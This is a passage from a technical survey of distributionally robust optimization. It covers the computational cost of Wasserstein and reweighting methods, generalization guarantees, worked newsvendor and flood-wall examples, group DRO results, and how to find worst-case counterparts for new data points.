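The objective is an average over data points, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, just as in ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues credit Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) and Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2022) with stochastic gradient methods of this kind. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure as a double loop. For each x in the batch, the inner loop searches for the v that maximises the expression in braces. The outer loop then takes one ordinary gradient step in θ, using these v as the data.

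The outer step can hold the best v fixed, even though it changes with θ. At a maximum, a small change in v has no first-order effect on the value, so the gradient of the inner maximum is ∇ℓ with respect to θ, evaluated at the best v. For example, if the loss is (v − θ)² for single numbers, the proximal step gives v − θ = (x − θ)/(1 − 2γ), and the maximum is (x − θ)²/(1 − 2γ). Its derivative with respect to θ is −2(x − θ)/(1 − 2γ), which equals −2(v − θ), the derivative of the loss with v held fixed.

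Suppose each batch has 100 points and each search takes 15 gradient steps. One update of θ then takes 1,500 gradients with respect to v and 100 with respect to θ, whether the dataset has 5,000 points or 5 million. A pass over 5,000 images takes 50 updates, or 80,000 gradients. If a gradient took ten million operations, about 780 passes would take the 6 × 10¹⁴ operations in the complaint. The number of operations in a pass is proportional to n, but the standard bounds on the number of updates depend on the target accuracy and the noise in the gradients, not on n.

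The capped version of the problem also requires a value for λ, which the user can treat as an extra parameter and minimise over together with θ. The gradient with respect to λ is δ² minus the average squared move, which the inner loop has already computed.

When the loss depends on v only through a score θ·v, as in logistic regression, each search is much easier because it covers one number instead of d. Moving v at right angles to θ is penalised but doesn't change the score, so the adversary moves v only along θ.

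### Reweighting with small batches

An adversary that can only reweight n data points has n unknowns, the weights q₁, …, qₙ. For a fixed θ, finding them usually only requires sorting the losses or solving for one or two numbers. The slowest step is evaluating the loss at every data point before each update, but some methods avoid this.

Take conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share α of the losses. It has a second formula,

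$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\max\big(0,\ \ell(\theta,x)-\eta\big)\Big\},$$

in which η is a threshold that separates the losses that count from those that don't. For the river losses 1, 0 and 4 with α = ⅔, setting η = 1 gives 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, as in the previous section. The formula contains a plain average over the data, so a single random data point is enough to estimate the gradient in θ and η.

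A simpler approach is to compute the worst-case weights within each batch, but this introduces a bias. Batches of two river readings have worst-case losses of 0.75, 3.25 and 3, which average 2.33 rather than the 2.5 for the full data. With batches of one, there is nothing to reweight, so the average falls to the ordinary loss of 1.67. The bias shrinks as the batches grow, and the batch size needed for a given accuracy does not have to grow with n.

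*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) studies methods of this kind for conditional value-at-risk and for χ²-divergence, with either a cap or a penalty. For convex losses, the number of gradients they need does not grow with n. Using the accompanying software adds three lines to an ordinary training loop. The experiments include ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, for which a program with n² variables would have more than a trillion of them.

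### Measured run times

Liu and colleagues' library covers 14 formulations of DRO and nine types of model. They timed seven of the formulations at two sample sizes, with and without the library's speed-ups, and the table shows four of the seven. With ten times the data, a running time proportional to n would grow tenfold, and one proportional to n² would grow a hundredfold.

| Formulation | Speed-ups | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Growth |
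|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | no | 1.84 s | 32.2 s | 18× |
| Kullback–Leibler | yes | 0.18 s | 2.25 s | 13× |
| Total variation | no | 4.03 s | 44.7 s | 11× |
| Total variation | yes | 0.08 s | 0.94 s | 12× |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | no | 114 s | 9,977 s | 87× |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | yes | 11.8 s | 141 s | 12× |
| Marginal | no | 40.8 s | over 7,200 s | over 176× |
| Marginal | yes | 0.14 s | 2.68 s | 19× |

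The computing time of the two reweighting methods grows roughly in proportion to n, even without the speed-ups. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO lets the user disregard a small share of corrupted data. Without the speed-ups, its computing time grows almost quadratically and reaches almost three hours on 10,000 points. The speed-ups reduce this to a little over two minutes, although this figure is rough because its standard error is 74 seconds.

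Some of the gain comes from how the library adds constraints, not from the mathematics. The underlying modelling software is slow when a Python loop adds them one by one, so the library adds them all at once. For the Kullback–Leibler method, the longer of the two original times was largely due to that loop.

Marginal DRO is different because its original formulation has an n × n matrix of variables, one for every pair of training points. It protects against changes in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Liu and colleagues replace the matrix with its row and column sums and keep distances only between near neighbours. This reduces memory and computation from quadratic to linear in n, but the library solves only an approximation of the original problem. The running times don't measure how much the approximation reduces accuracy.

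The timings leave out standard Wasserstein DRO, the formulation that the complaint is about. For linear models, the library uses reformulations like those above, which turn the ambiguity set into a penalty added to the average loss. It trains neural networks approximately, in PyTorch. Another library, *skwdro* (Florian, Azizian and colleagues, 2026), wraps an existing PyTorch model and makes its loss Wasserstein-robust using entropic smoothing, which a later section explains.

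### When a single search becomes hard

The discussion of proximal steps so far assumes that the inner loop finds the best v. Whether it does depends on γ. The loss may curve upwards in v, which makes several peaks possible, while the penalty curves downwards. The search is easy when the penalty's downward curvature is stronger than the loss's upward curvature.

Suppose the upward curvature of the loss in v is at most ρ in every direction. More precisely, suppose that subtracting (ρ/2)‖v‖² from the loss leaves a concave function, which mathematicians call ρ-weak concavity. We can then split the objective of the proximal step into two parts:

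$$\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2=\Big[\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{\rho}{2}\|v\|^2\Big]+\Big[\frac{\rho}{2}\|v\|^2-\frac1{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big].$$

The left bracket is concave by assumption. The right bracket has curvature ρ − 1/γ in every direction, which is negative exactly when γ < 1/ρ. Below that limit, the whole objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent reaches from any starting point. For the loss v², ρ = 2, so the limit is 0.5. The river example, with γ ≈ 0.140, was well below it.

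Cheng and colleagues state the same limit. They assume that the loss is "weakly convex-weakly concave", meaning weakly convex in θ and weakly concave in v, and only the condition on v matters here. Xu and colleagues need a similar condition for their continuous reference distribution. They require γ to be below 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change. In their attack on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, they set γ to 10 in each of three stages, so the guarantee would require L to be below 0.1.

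Searches slow down as γ approaches the limit. Suppose the curvature of the loss lies between −ρ and ρ. Gradient ascent with a standard step size is then guaranteed to reduce the distance to the peak by a factor of 100 within 12 steps if γ is half the limit, and within 86 steps if γ is nine tenths of the limit.

Above the limit there may be several peaks. For example, the loss 1 − cos v, for a single number v, has ρ = 1. With γ = 2 and a starting point of x = 0, the adversary does equally well by moving to 1.90 or to −1.90, but gradient ascent from exactly 0 doesn't move because the gradient there is zero. With other losses the peaks have different heights, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one close to x. The duality formula still holds, but in that case the program trains θ against a weaker adversary than intended and underestimates the worst-case loss.

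Some losses have no safe range. Many neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, v), which has infinite upward curvature at its corner at zero. Suppose that function is itself the loss and x = −γ/2. The adversary then does equally well by staying at x or moving a distance γ, because the penalty for moving exactly cancels the gain of γ/2. This tie exists for every positive γ. Rounding off the corner restores a safe range, but a narrow one if the curve bends sharply. The piecewise-affine reformulation works with corners because it handles each straight piece separately, but a large network can have far too many pieces for that.

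The limit on γ also restricts how far the data can move. At the peak, the move v − x equals γ times the gradient of the loss with respect to v. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, any γ in the safe range keeps the move shorter than G/ρ. Cheng and colleagues object that this confines the method to small perturbations. Their own convergence theorem covers every γ, but for large γ it guarantees only a stationary point, which may be a local solution.

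### Which formulations the complaint fits

In the table, b is the batch size, J is the number of gradient steps in each search, K is the number of affine pieces and m is the number of limits on the data.

| Method | Cost per step | Dependence on n | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis test over all detectors | One program with n² variables, n counting both samples | n⁴ if the solver's cost is quadratic in the variables; n² per iteration for first-order methods | W1 balls |
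| Original marginal DRO | One program with an n × n matrix | At least n² | Shift in the inputs only |
| Piecewise-affine reformulation | One convex program of size nKm | Linear in size | W1, few pieces, slopes and intercepts affine in θ |
| Stochastic gradients with proximal steps | b(J + 1) gradients | None per update, linear per pass | Smooth loss and γ < 1/ρ to guarantee the best v |
| Reweighting, full data | n gradients and a sort | About linear | Adversary stays on the sample |
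| Reweighting, batches | b gradients | None per update | Convex loss for the guarantee; some bias from small batches |

The complaint applies to the top two rows and to problems where the data can take only a fixed list of values and the user writes out a variable for every possible move. Measuring a radius can also involve an n² problem, because computing the W2 distance between two unpaired samples of n points is itself a transport problem with n² variables. Xu and colleagues solve such problems on samples of 200 and 500 digits to compare adversaries. Solving a transport problem is unnecessary after exact proximal steps, because W2 is then the square root of the average squared move.

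For a neural network trained against a single W2 ball, the computation per update does not grow with n. The serious obstacle is finding v when γ is large. A reference distribution with a density leads to the same proximal step at every x, with the same peaks and the same limit on γ, so this obstacle has little to do with discreteness.

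## Do decisions trained against a discrete worst case perform well on new data?

Training against a discrete worst case can come with a guarantee on new data. In the strongest current theorems, a Wasserstein ball around a sample of n points has a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, and the worst-case loss over that ball bounds the true loss with high probability. The proofs don't require the worst-case distribution to have a density. They concern only how the trained θ performs on new data, not how to find the worst-case counterpart of a new data point. Some robust methods produce the same decision as ERM, or nearly the same, but usually because of the choice of ball and the capacity of the model rather than the discreteness of the worst case.

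### Choosing a ball that contains the true distribution

Let P* be the distribution that produces both the sample and future data. If W1(P, P*) ≤ δ, then P* is one of the distributions the adversary can choose, so the true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. This holds for every θ at once, including the θ that training selects. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based the first out-of-sample guarantee for Wasserstein DRO on this argument. ERM has no comparable guarantee. It selects the θ with the lowest average loss on the sample, so its training loss tends to be lower than its loss on new data.

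The radius has to be at least as large as the distance between a random sample and P*. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives a sufficient size for W1 when d > 2 and P* has light tails, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare. For large enough n, the ball contains P* with probability at least 1 − η if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d},$$

where c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails. For d = 2 the rate is n^(−1/2) with a logarithmic correction.

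Without the constants and the logarithm, the radius for 10,000 data points is 0.01 when d = 2 and 0.83 when d = 50. Halving the radius takes four times as much data when d = 2 and 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as much when d = 50.

The rate is slow because a sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. To turn P* into any distribution on the sample points, each bit of probability has to move at least as far as the nearest point. Suppose P* has 50 independent standard normal coordinates. The W1 distance from P* to a single point at the origin is about 7.0, and 10,000 points cannot halve it. The distance stays above 3.6 wherever the points lie, which follows from comparing the volume of small balls around them with the highest value of the density. In two dimensions, 10,000 points can reduce the distance from 1.25 to around 0.02.

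Discreteness plays a part here because the bound applies to every distribution with 10,000 atoms. A reference distribution with a density could be closer to P*, but the user would have to estimate that density from the same 10,000 points.

Real data often vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites estimates of about 13 effective dimensions for MNIST digits, 26 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. With n = 10,000, the radius n^(−1/d) is 0.49 for d = 13, compared with 0.99 for d = 784, the number of pixels in a digit image. Even with d = 13, halving the radius takes about 8,000 times as much data.

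### Why the ball doesn't have to contain it

Kuhn and colleagues point out that the guarantee can hold even if the ambiguity set does not contain P*, although containing it is sufficient. The worst-case loss needs to exceed the true loss only for the loss functions that the model can produce.

If the loss is linear, ℓ(θ, v) = θ·v, and v can take any value, the worst-case loss over a W1 ball of radius δ is θ·x̄ + δ‖θ‖, where x̄ is the sample mean. The true loss is θ·μ, where μ is the true mean, so the guarantee holds for every θ exactly when δ ≥ ‖μ − x̄‖. With the 50 normal coordinates and 10,000 points, a radius of 0.082 is large enough with 95% probability. This is less than a fortieth of the radius needed to contain P*, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of points n grows.

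*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2019) turned a related idea into a rule for choosing δ. The rule uses the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution, not necessarily P*, for which the truly best θ is optimal, as *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) explains. When estimating a mean with squared error, for instance, the truly best θ is μ. The distribution with mean μ that is nearest to the sample is the sample itself shifted by μ − x̄, so the required radius is again ‖μ − x̄‖.

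This was the first rule for choosing the radius without the n^(−1/d) rate. Its main limitation is that the result holds only as n goes to infinity with d fixed, so it is of little use for a dataset of 500 points with 200 coordinates each.

### Robust training as a penalty on steep losses

The previous section showed that Wasserstein DRO acts as a penalty on the size of θ in two kinds of linear model. For small δ, this link with regularisation holds much more generally.

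Suppose the adversary moves each xᵢ by a small amount uᵢ. The loss at that point rises by about ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ)·uᵢ, where the gradient is with respect to the data. Under W2 she maximises the average of these gains while keeping the average of ‖uᵢ‖² at or below δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, she does best by moving each point along its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. This gives

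$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,x_i)+\delta\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Gao shows that the error in this approximation is at most Lδ² if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. For the river readings −1, 0 and 2, with loss v² and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.67 + 0.5 × 2.58 ≈ 2.96. The exact worst-case loss was 3.21, so the error is 0.25, below the limit of Lδ² = 0.5.

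Under W1, the penalty is δ times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues state that this is exact for any δ when the loss is convex in v and the data can take any value. In a neural network, the W2 penalty depends on how sensitive the loss is to its inputs, and it can be sensitive even when the weights are small.

Adversarial training lets each data point move by up to δ, whereas W2 DRO shares one movement budget across all points. For linear regression with squared error and movable inputs, the two penalties have the same form, except that adversarial training uses the average absolute error where W2 DRO uses the root-mean-square error. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) discusses this relationship.

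The penalty also explains why a radius of order 1/√n is enough. For a fixed θ, the average loss over n points typically differs from the true expected loss by the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. If P* has suitable tails, a loss with small gradients cannot have a large standard deviation. A penalty of order 1/√n times the size of the gradient therefore covers the sampling error.

### Guarantees for finite samples

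Gao makes this argument precise through a condition on P* called a transportation-information inequality. It requires a constant τ such that

$$W_p(Q,P^*)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P^*)}\quad\text{for every }Q,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. For W1 the condition means that the tails are about as light as those of a normal distribution, which includes all bounded data. The W2 version is stricter. For independent standard normal coordinates, τ = 2 in any dimension.

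If θ is fixed in advance, the true loss is at most the sample average plus √(τt/n) times the steepest slope, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). But training fits θ to the data, so the bound has to hold for all θ at once. To ensure this, Gao's first method adds a term that grows with the number of parameters, which makes the radius of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, when θ has d entries. The table compares the W1 radii for 50 standard normal coordinates at 95% confidence.

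| What the radius has to achieve | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The ball contains P* | above 3.6 | above 3.3 |
| Gao's bound, every θ in a 50-dimensional set of diameter 1 | 0.32 | 0.038 |
| Direct calculation, all linear losses | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| Gao's bound, one θ fixed in advance | 0.024 | 0.0024 |

With a hundred times more data, the values in the first row barely change, while those in the other rows shrink by a factor of eight to ten. Gao's second method takes one limit on steepness at a time and considers only the losses below it. For linear predictors, it gives a radius that depends on the typical length of the data vectors, not directly on their number of coordinates.

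These bounds are approximate, because the true loss may exceed the worst-case loss by a small remainder, of order 1/n in the best cases. They also require a smooth loss, which means a bounded slope for W1 and a gradient that doesn't change too fast for W2. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) extends the approach to losses made of several smooth pieces. Its bounds have error terms that vanish only as the radius δ goes to zero, so they are of limited use to someone who keeps δ fixed to protect against a real shift.

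*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the remainder for W2. With high probability, the worst-case loss is at least the true loss for every θ if δ lies between a lower limit of order 1/√n and an upper limit that hardly depends on n. The theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded convex set and that the losses have bounded, smooth derivatives. It also requires that no θ makes the loss flat across all the data, and that the losses behave regularly near their maximum. Without the last condition, the result still holds, but the upper limit on δ is less explicit.

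The radius needs an upper limit because a large enough ball makes the bound useless. If the adversary can move all the mass to where the loss is largest, the worst-case loss is the maximum loss. In the flood example, raising all three river readings to 3 metres takes a W2 radius of √((16 + 9 + 1)/3) ≈ 2.94. From that radius on, the adversary can always flood the town, so the worst-case loss no longer depends on the data.

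The same theorem covers shifts between training and deployment. It accounts for sampling error with a quantity δₙ of order 1/√n. The worst-case loss bounds the expected loss under every distribution within √(δ(δ − δₙ)) of P*. If δ is 0.5 and δₙ is 0.01, this distance is 0.495, so sampling error reduces the distance by only 1% from δ. A hospital group could apply the bound to a new hospital if it knew from other evidence that the new slides were within 0.495 of the old ones.

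### From smooth losses to neural networks

Requiring a smooth loss excludes many neural networks, because their activation functions often have corners. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove exact bounds for any continuous loss, including those with corners, on bounded data that may mix numbers and categories. Their radius limits the average transport cost. When the cost is distance, this limit is the usual W1 radius δ, of order 1/√n. When the cost is squared distance, the limit is δ², so the W2 radius δ has to be of order n^(−1/4). For 10,000 points, ignoring constants, that is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that Azizian and colleagues need for smooth losses.

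The theorem also requires a large sample. The sample size must exceed a large multiple of the square of a complexity term. This term grows like the square root of the number of parameters, so the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the critical transport cost, beyond which the bound becomes useless, is 1, and that the complexity term equals the square root of the number of parameters. The theorem then requires more than 36,000 data points per parameter. Large networks usually have more parameters than data points, so the theorem formally covers them but cannot certify them at realistic sample sizes. In the later theory, the required sample size therefore grows with the capacity of the model instead of the dimension of the data.

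Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) studies regression without assuming a fixed parametric form. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) covers ambiguity sets based on optimal transport alone and sets that combine it with reweighting.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* addresses networks that resist perturbations of their training data but not of new data. It modifies the objective to guard against both sampling error and adversarial noise. The resulting guarantee doesn't require the loss to be bounded or Lipschitz (limited in slope), but it is asymptotic. The theory implies that too large a radius can harm performance on unperturbed data.

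### The newsvendor who gains nothing from W1

A newsvendor must order θ papers before knowing the demand v. Suppose each unsold paper costs 1 and each missing paper costs 3. The loss is

$$\ell(\theta,v)=\max\{\theta-v,\ 3(v-\theta)\}.$$

If past demand was 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, ERM orders 40, the 75th percentile, at an average cost of 18.

If an adversary can shift the demand distribution by up to δ in W1 distance, and demand can take any value, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus 3δ. This is because the loss is convex and its steepest slope is 3 for every θ. The 3δ term doesn't depend on θ, so the robust order is still 40 however large δ is. The newsvendor has a valid upper bound on his cost, but his decision hasn't changed.

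This result arises because W1 weights every unit of distance equally, so the most cost the adversary can add per unit of distance is the steepest slope of the cost function, and that slope doesn't depend on the order. Discreteness is not the cause, since the adversary can add the same 3δ by raising the highest demand or by spreading its mass smoothly over higher values with the same average move. The result also holds if a density replaces the five observations, and the robust order is then the 75th percentile of that density.

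Changing either fact changes the decision. Suppose the order depends on features such as the weather through weights θ, and the adversary can alter those features too. With Euclidean distance, the steepest slope is then 3√(1 + ‖θ‖²), so the robust problem penalises large weights. Limits on demand can matter too. If an unsold paper cost more than a missing one, the adversary would lower demand, but only as far as zero. Gao shows that, for a newsvendor with features and non-negative demand, the penalty is still at least a fixed fraction of δ times the steepest slope.

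Under W2, long moves cost more per unit of distance, and the reduction to ERM disappears. Let h be the cost of an unsold paper and b the cost of a missing one. For a multiplier λ, the proximal step from x compares two moves: up by b/(2λ), to make the shortage worse, or down by h/(2λ), to make the surplus worse. Putting the better of the two into the dual formula gives a worst-case loss of

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\delta^2+\frac{bh}{4\lambda}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\Big(\theta-\frac{b-h}{4\lambda},\,x_i\Big)\Big\}.$$

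The last term is the ordinary average cost of a smaller order. It is lowest when that smaller order equals the ERM order, and the first two terms are lowest at λ = √(bh)/(2δ). The robust order is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{robust}}=\theta_{\text{ERM}}+\frac{\delta\,(b-h)}{2\sqrt{bh}} .$$

With b = 3, h = 1 and δ = 5, the newsvendor orders 42.9 papers instead of 40. The formula is Scarf's 1958 rule with the ERM order in place of the mean and δ in place of the standard deviation. If the two costs are equal, W2 also gives the ERM order.

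The table shows what the change does to the average cost on new data.

| New demand | Order 40 | Order 42.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Every value 5 higher | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| Every value 5 lower | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Worst case within W2 radius 5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |

The larger order saves 1.7 if demand rises by 5 and costs about 0.6 more otherwise. Its worst-case cost is also lower, but whether the newsvendor is better off depends on how demand moves. The W1 result and the W2 formula both apply unchanged when the reference distribution has a density. An entropic penalty, explained in a later section, can also change the decision.

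### Reweighting in classifiers

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a similar reduction for f-divergence balls. When a classifier's loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the adversary moves weight from correctly classified points to errors. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the size of the ball and the ordinary error rate. If the adversary can raise each error's weight to 1.5 times its original value, an error rate of 10% becomes 15%, and one of 12% becomes 18%. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate never has a higher worst-case error rate, so an ERM classifier is also a robust one. The robust problem cannot separate classifiers whose worst-case error rates have reached 100%, even if their ordinary error rates differ.

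This argument uses only the two values of the loss and the adversary's freedom to reweight any point, so it holds equally when the reference distribution has a density. The problem comes from the ball, which includes implausible distributions in which only the classifier's mistakes become more common. Hu and co-authors addressed this by making the adversary reweight whole groups of data, so that it cannot single out the errors within a group.

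Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) tested a group adversary on large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA dataset has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. The table gives the accuracy on new images from the worst group.

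| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard penalty on weights | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, both methods fitted nearly all the training images in every group. Training loss was then close to zero even in the worst group, which left the adversary almost nothing to emphasise. The strong penalty stopped the network from fitting everything, so the adversary's weights began to affect training. The penalty did not help by itself, since ERM did worse with it on both datasets. Model capacity explains the failure under the standard penalty better than the ball does, because the same group adversary worked well with the strong penalty.

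*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar, 2022) explains theoretically why reweighting the training examples can produce the same model as ERM. In the linear regression case, gradient descent starts from θ = 0 and gives each example a weight qᵢ, which may change at each step. Every update is a linear combination of the input vectors x₁, …, xₙ, so θ is always one too. If there are more coordinates than data points and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore leads to the same θ as ERM.

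The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks, under conditions on how the weights converge. It also shows that weak regularisation doesn't help if the network still fits the training data almost perfectly, which agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and co-authors.

The linear argument doesn't directly apply to a Wasserstein adversary, because this adversary moves the inputs. The updates then combine the moved points instead of the original ones, so the final θ can differ from that of ERM. A large network may still fit the moved training points but fail on new points moved in similar ways. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* addresses this failure.

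If the reference distribution had a density, a network could not reach zero loss just by memorising 56 images. But that density has to be fitted to the same 56 images, and it helps only if the images drawn from it resemble new images of waterbirds on land.

### A decision that discreteness does spoil

Reweighting a finite sample can lead to a poor decision when the outcome depends on values outside the sample. Suppose a town wants the lowest flood wall with a worst-case failure probability of at most 5%, but has only three river readings: −1, 0 and 2 metres. A reweighting adversary cannot put the river above 2 metres, so the calculated worst-case failure probability of a 2.01-metre wall is zero. If the river's height follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5/3, that wall fails 6% of the time.

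Using either a different ball or a continuous reference corrects the false certainty. With a W2 ball of radius 0.5 around the same readings, the wall must be 4.24 metres high, which is safe but twice the 2.12 metres that the true distribution requires. If the reference is the true normal distribution and the adversary can multiply its density by at most 1.5, the wall is 2.37 metres high and fails about 3% of the time.

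The continuous reference gives the better result here because it is correct. If the town had assumed a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.29, the same method would have produced a wall of 1.83 metres. That wall would be lower than a flood already on record and would fail almost 8% of the time.

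## What does it take to find the worst case for a new data point?

Someone running a stress test needs the worst case itself, whereas a newsvendor no longer needs the worst-case distribution after choosing an order. Xu and colleagues give the example of a power network operator who has limited historical records and wants to know whether an unseen scenario could cause a catastrophic failure. If x records one hour of demand and wind across the network, and the loss is the unmet demand, then the worst-case counterpart v is a similar hour in which much more demand goes unmet. For a medical predictor, v might be a slightly altered patient record that leads to a wrong prognosis. Xu and colleagues also propose a use in privacy, where a database would release v in place of x to make the original harder for an observer to identify.

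The experiments in the three papers that argue for continuous methods use synthetic data and standard image collections, so the uses in power grids and medicine are still proposals. A worst-case sample v also comes with no estimate of how likely it is, so an engineer still has to judge whether it could happen. Squared distance treats demand rising in one town and falling in the next as just as plausible as demand rising in both, even if the same cold weather drives demand in both towns.

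### A detector with gaps

The objection that discrete methods can't handle new data is strongest in robust hypothesis testing, where the detector may take any form. The best detector for worst-case distributions Q₁ and Q₂ chooses the one under which the observed value is more probable, so it can't classify a value that has probability zero under both.

Xu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with samples from N(0, 1) and N(2, 1.2). The discrete method only moves probability between training samples, so its solution can't be applied to separate test samples. Their own method learns a map that moves any point on the line, so they can apply it to both training and test samples. The example compares the shapes of the distributions but doesn't compare the detectors' error rates.

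In the earlier example, with one reading at 0, one at 4 and W1 radii of 1, one worst-case pair has Q₁ putting ¾ of its mass on 0 and ¼ on 4, and Q₂ doing the reverse. The best detector for this pair reports the first population at 0 and the second at 4, and its two error probabilities add up to ½. The pair puts no mass at 1, so it does not determine what to report there, but the choice matters because the balls also contain distributions with mass between the readings.

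Suppose the detector assigns a new point to the population of the nearest reading. The adversary can move almost half of each sample just past the midpoint, which raises each error probability to almost ½. The sum of the error probabilities is then close to 1, the same as for guessing by coin toss.

Kernel smoothing assigns each new value a weighted average of the detector's outputs at the training points, with nearer points counting more. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1, the worst-case total error is 0.71. The best standard deviation lowers it to about 0.61, which is still above the optimum of 0.5. This supports Xu and colleagues' objection that smoothing loses minimax optimality.

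But another way of filling the gap does reach the optimum. When v is between 0 and 4, the detector answers at random, reporting the first population with probability 1 − v/4. Moving mass by one unit raises an error probability by at most ¼. With a radius of 1, each error is at most ¼, so the total is at most ½. No detector can do better, because every detector has a total error of at least ½ on the pair above.

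A similar repair exists for any two samples under W1 when the aim is to minimise the total error. Let p(v) be the probability that the detector reports the first population at v. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the adversary's prices per unit of distance in the two balls. For each point xᵢ in the first sample, let aᵢ be her best gain, after paying for transport, from moving its mass to a training point. Define bⱼ in the same way for each point x′ⱼ in the second sample. A new location v gives her no additional advantage if

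$$1-\min_i\big(a_i+\lambda_1\|v-x_i\|\big)\ \le\ p(v)\ \le\ \min_j\big(b_j+\lambda_2\|v-x'_j\|\big).$$

The triangle inequality guarantees that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one, so a suitable p(v) always exists. The linear program already solved for the detector gives the prices and gains, so classifying a new value doesn't require solving another one. It requires computing the distance from the new value to each training point, which means 10,000 distances for two classes of 5,000 digits each.

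The gaps therefore come from reading the detector off the worst-case pair, not from the minimax problem itself. This argument relies on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't extend to the W2 balls in Xu and colleagues' illustration. Sinkhorn-based tests, explained in a later section, also give results away from the training points.

### A new search with the model held fixed

A detector with parameters θ is defined at every point. Zhu and colleagues use a score f(θ, v), assigning v to one population when the score is negative and to the other when it isn't. The worst-case counterpart of a new point x is then the solution of the usual proximal step, which depends on x, θ and γ but not on the training data.

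Suppose a single number v has the score v − 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest log(1 + exp(v − 2)) as one possible loss for the population with negative scores. With γ = 1 and a new reading of x = 1, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 moves v from 1 to 1.27, then 1.32 and 1.34, and settles at about 1.341.

Calling this search "retraining" is therefore misleading. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, the search adjusts only the 768 numbers in v, whereas retraining the classifier would adjust about 920,000 weights.

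The word is more accurate when γ is large and the proximal step has several peaks. During joint training, each v follows a peak that shifts as θ changes. A new search that starts from x with the final θ may climb a different peak, and recovering the original one could require repeating the training run. If γ is below 1/ρ, where ρ bounds the upward curvature of the loss, there is only one peak, so this problem does not arise.

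A result by Cheng and colleagues implies that, below that limit, the worst cases for two data points a distance r apart are at most r/(1 − γρ) apart. In the river example with loss v², ρ = 2 and γ ≈ 0.140, so the factor is 1.387, the same factor by which the adversary stretched the readings. A user who has stored the worst cases for old data can therefore start the search for a new point from the worst case of the nearest old point.

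The search requires the label because the loss depends on it. A hospital with an undiagnosed slide would have to run one search for each possible diagnosis. Some learned maps also take the label as an input, including those of Cheng and colleagues and the CIFAR-10 map of Zhu and colleagues.

The strength of the adversary is easier to change with a search than with a map. With a search, the user puts a new γ into the proximal step, whereas a map trained for one γ generally gives wrong answers for another. If the radius is capped, the user may also have to adjust λ so that a new batch of data uses the whole budget, which means repeating the searches for several values of λ.

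### New samples need new starting points

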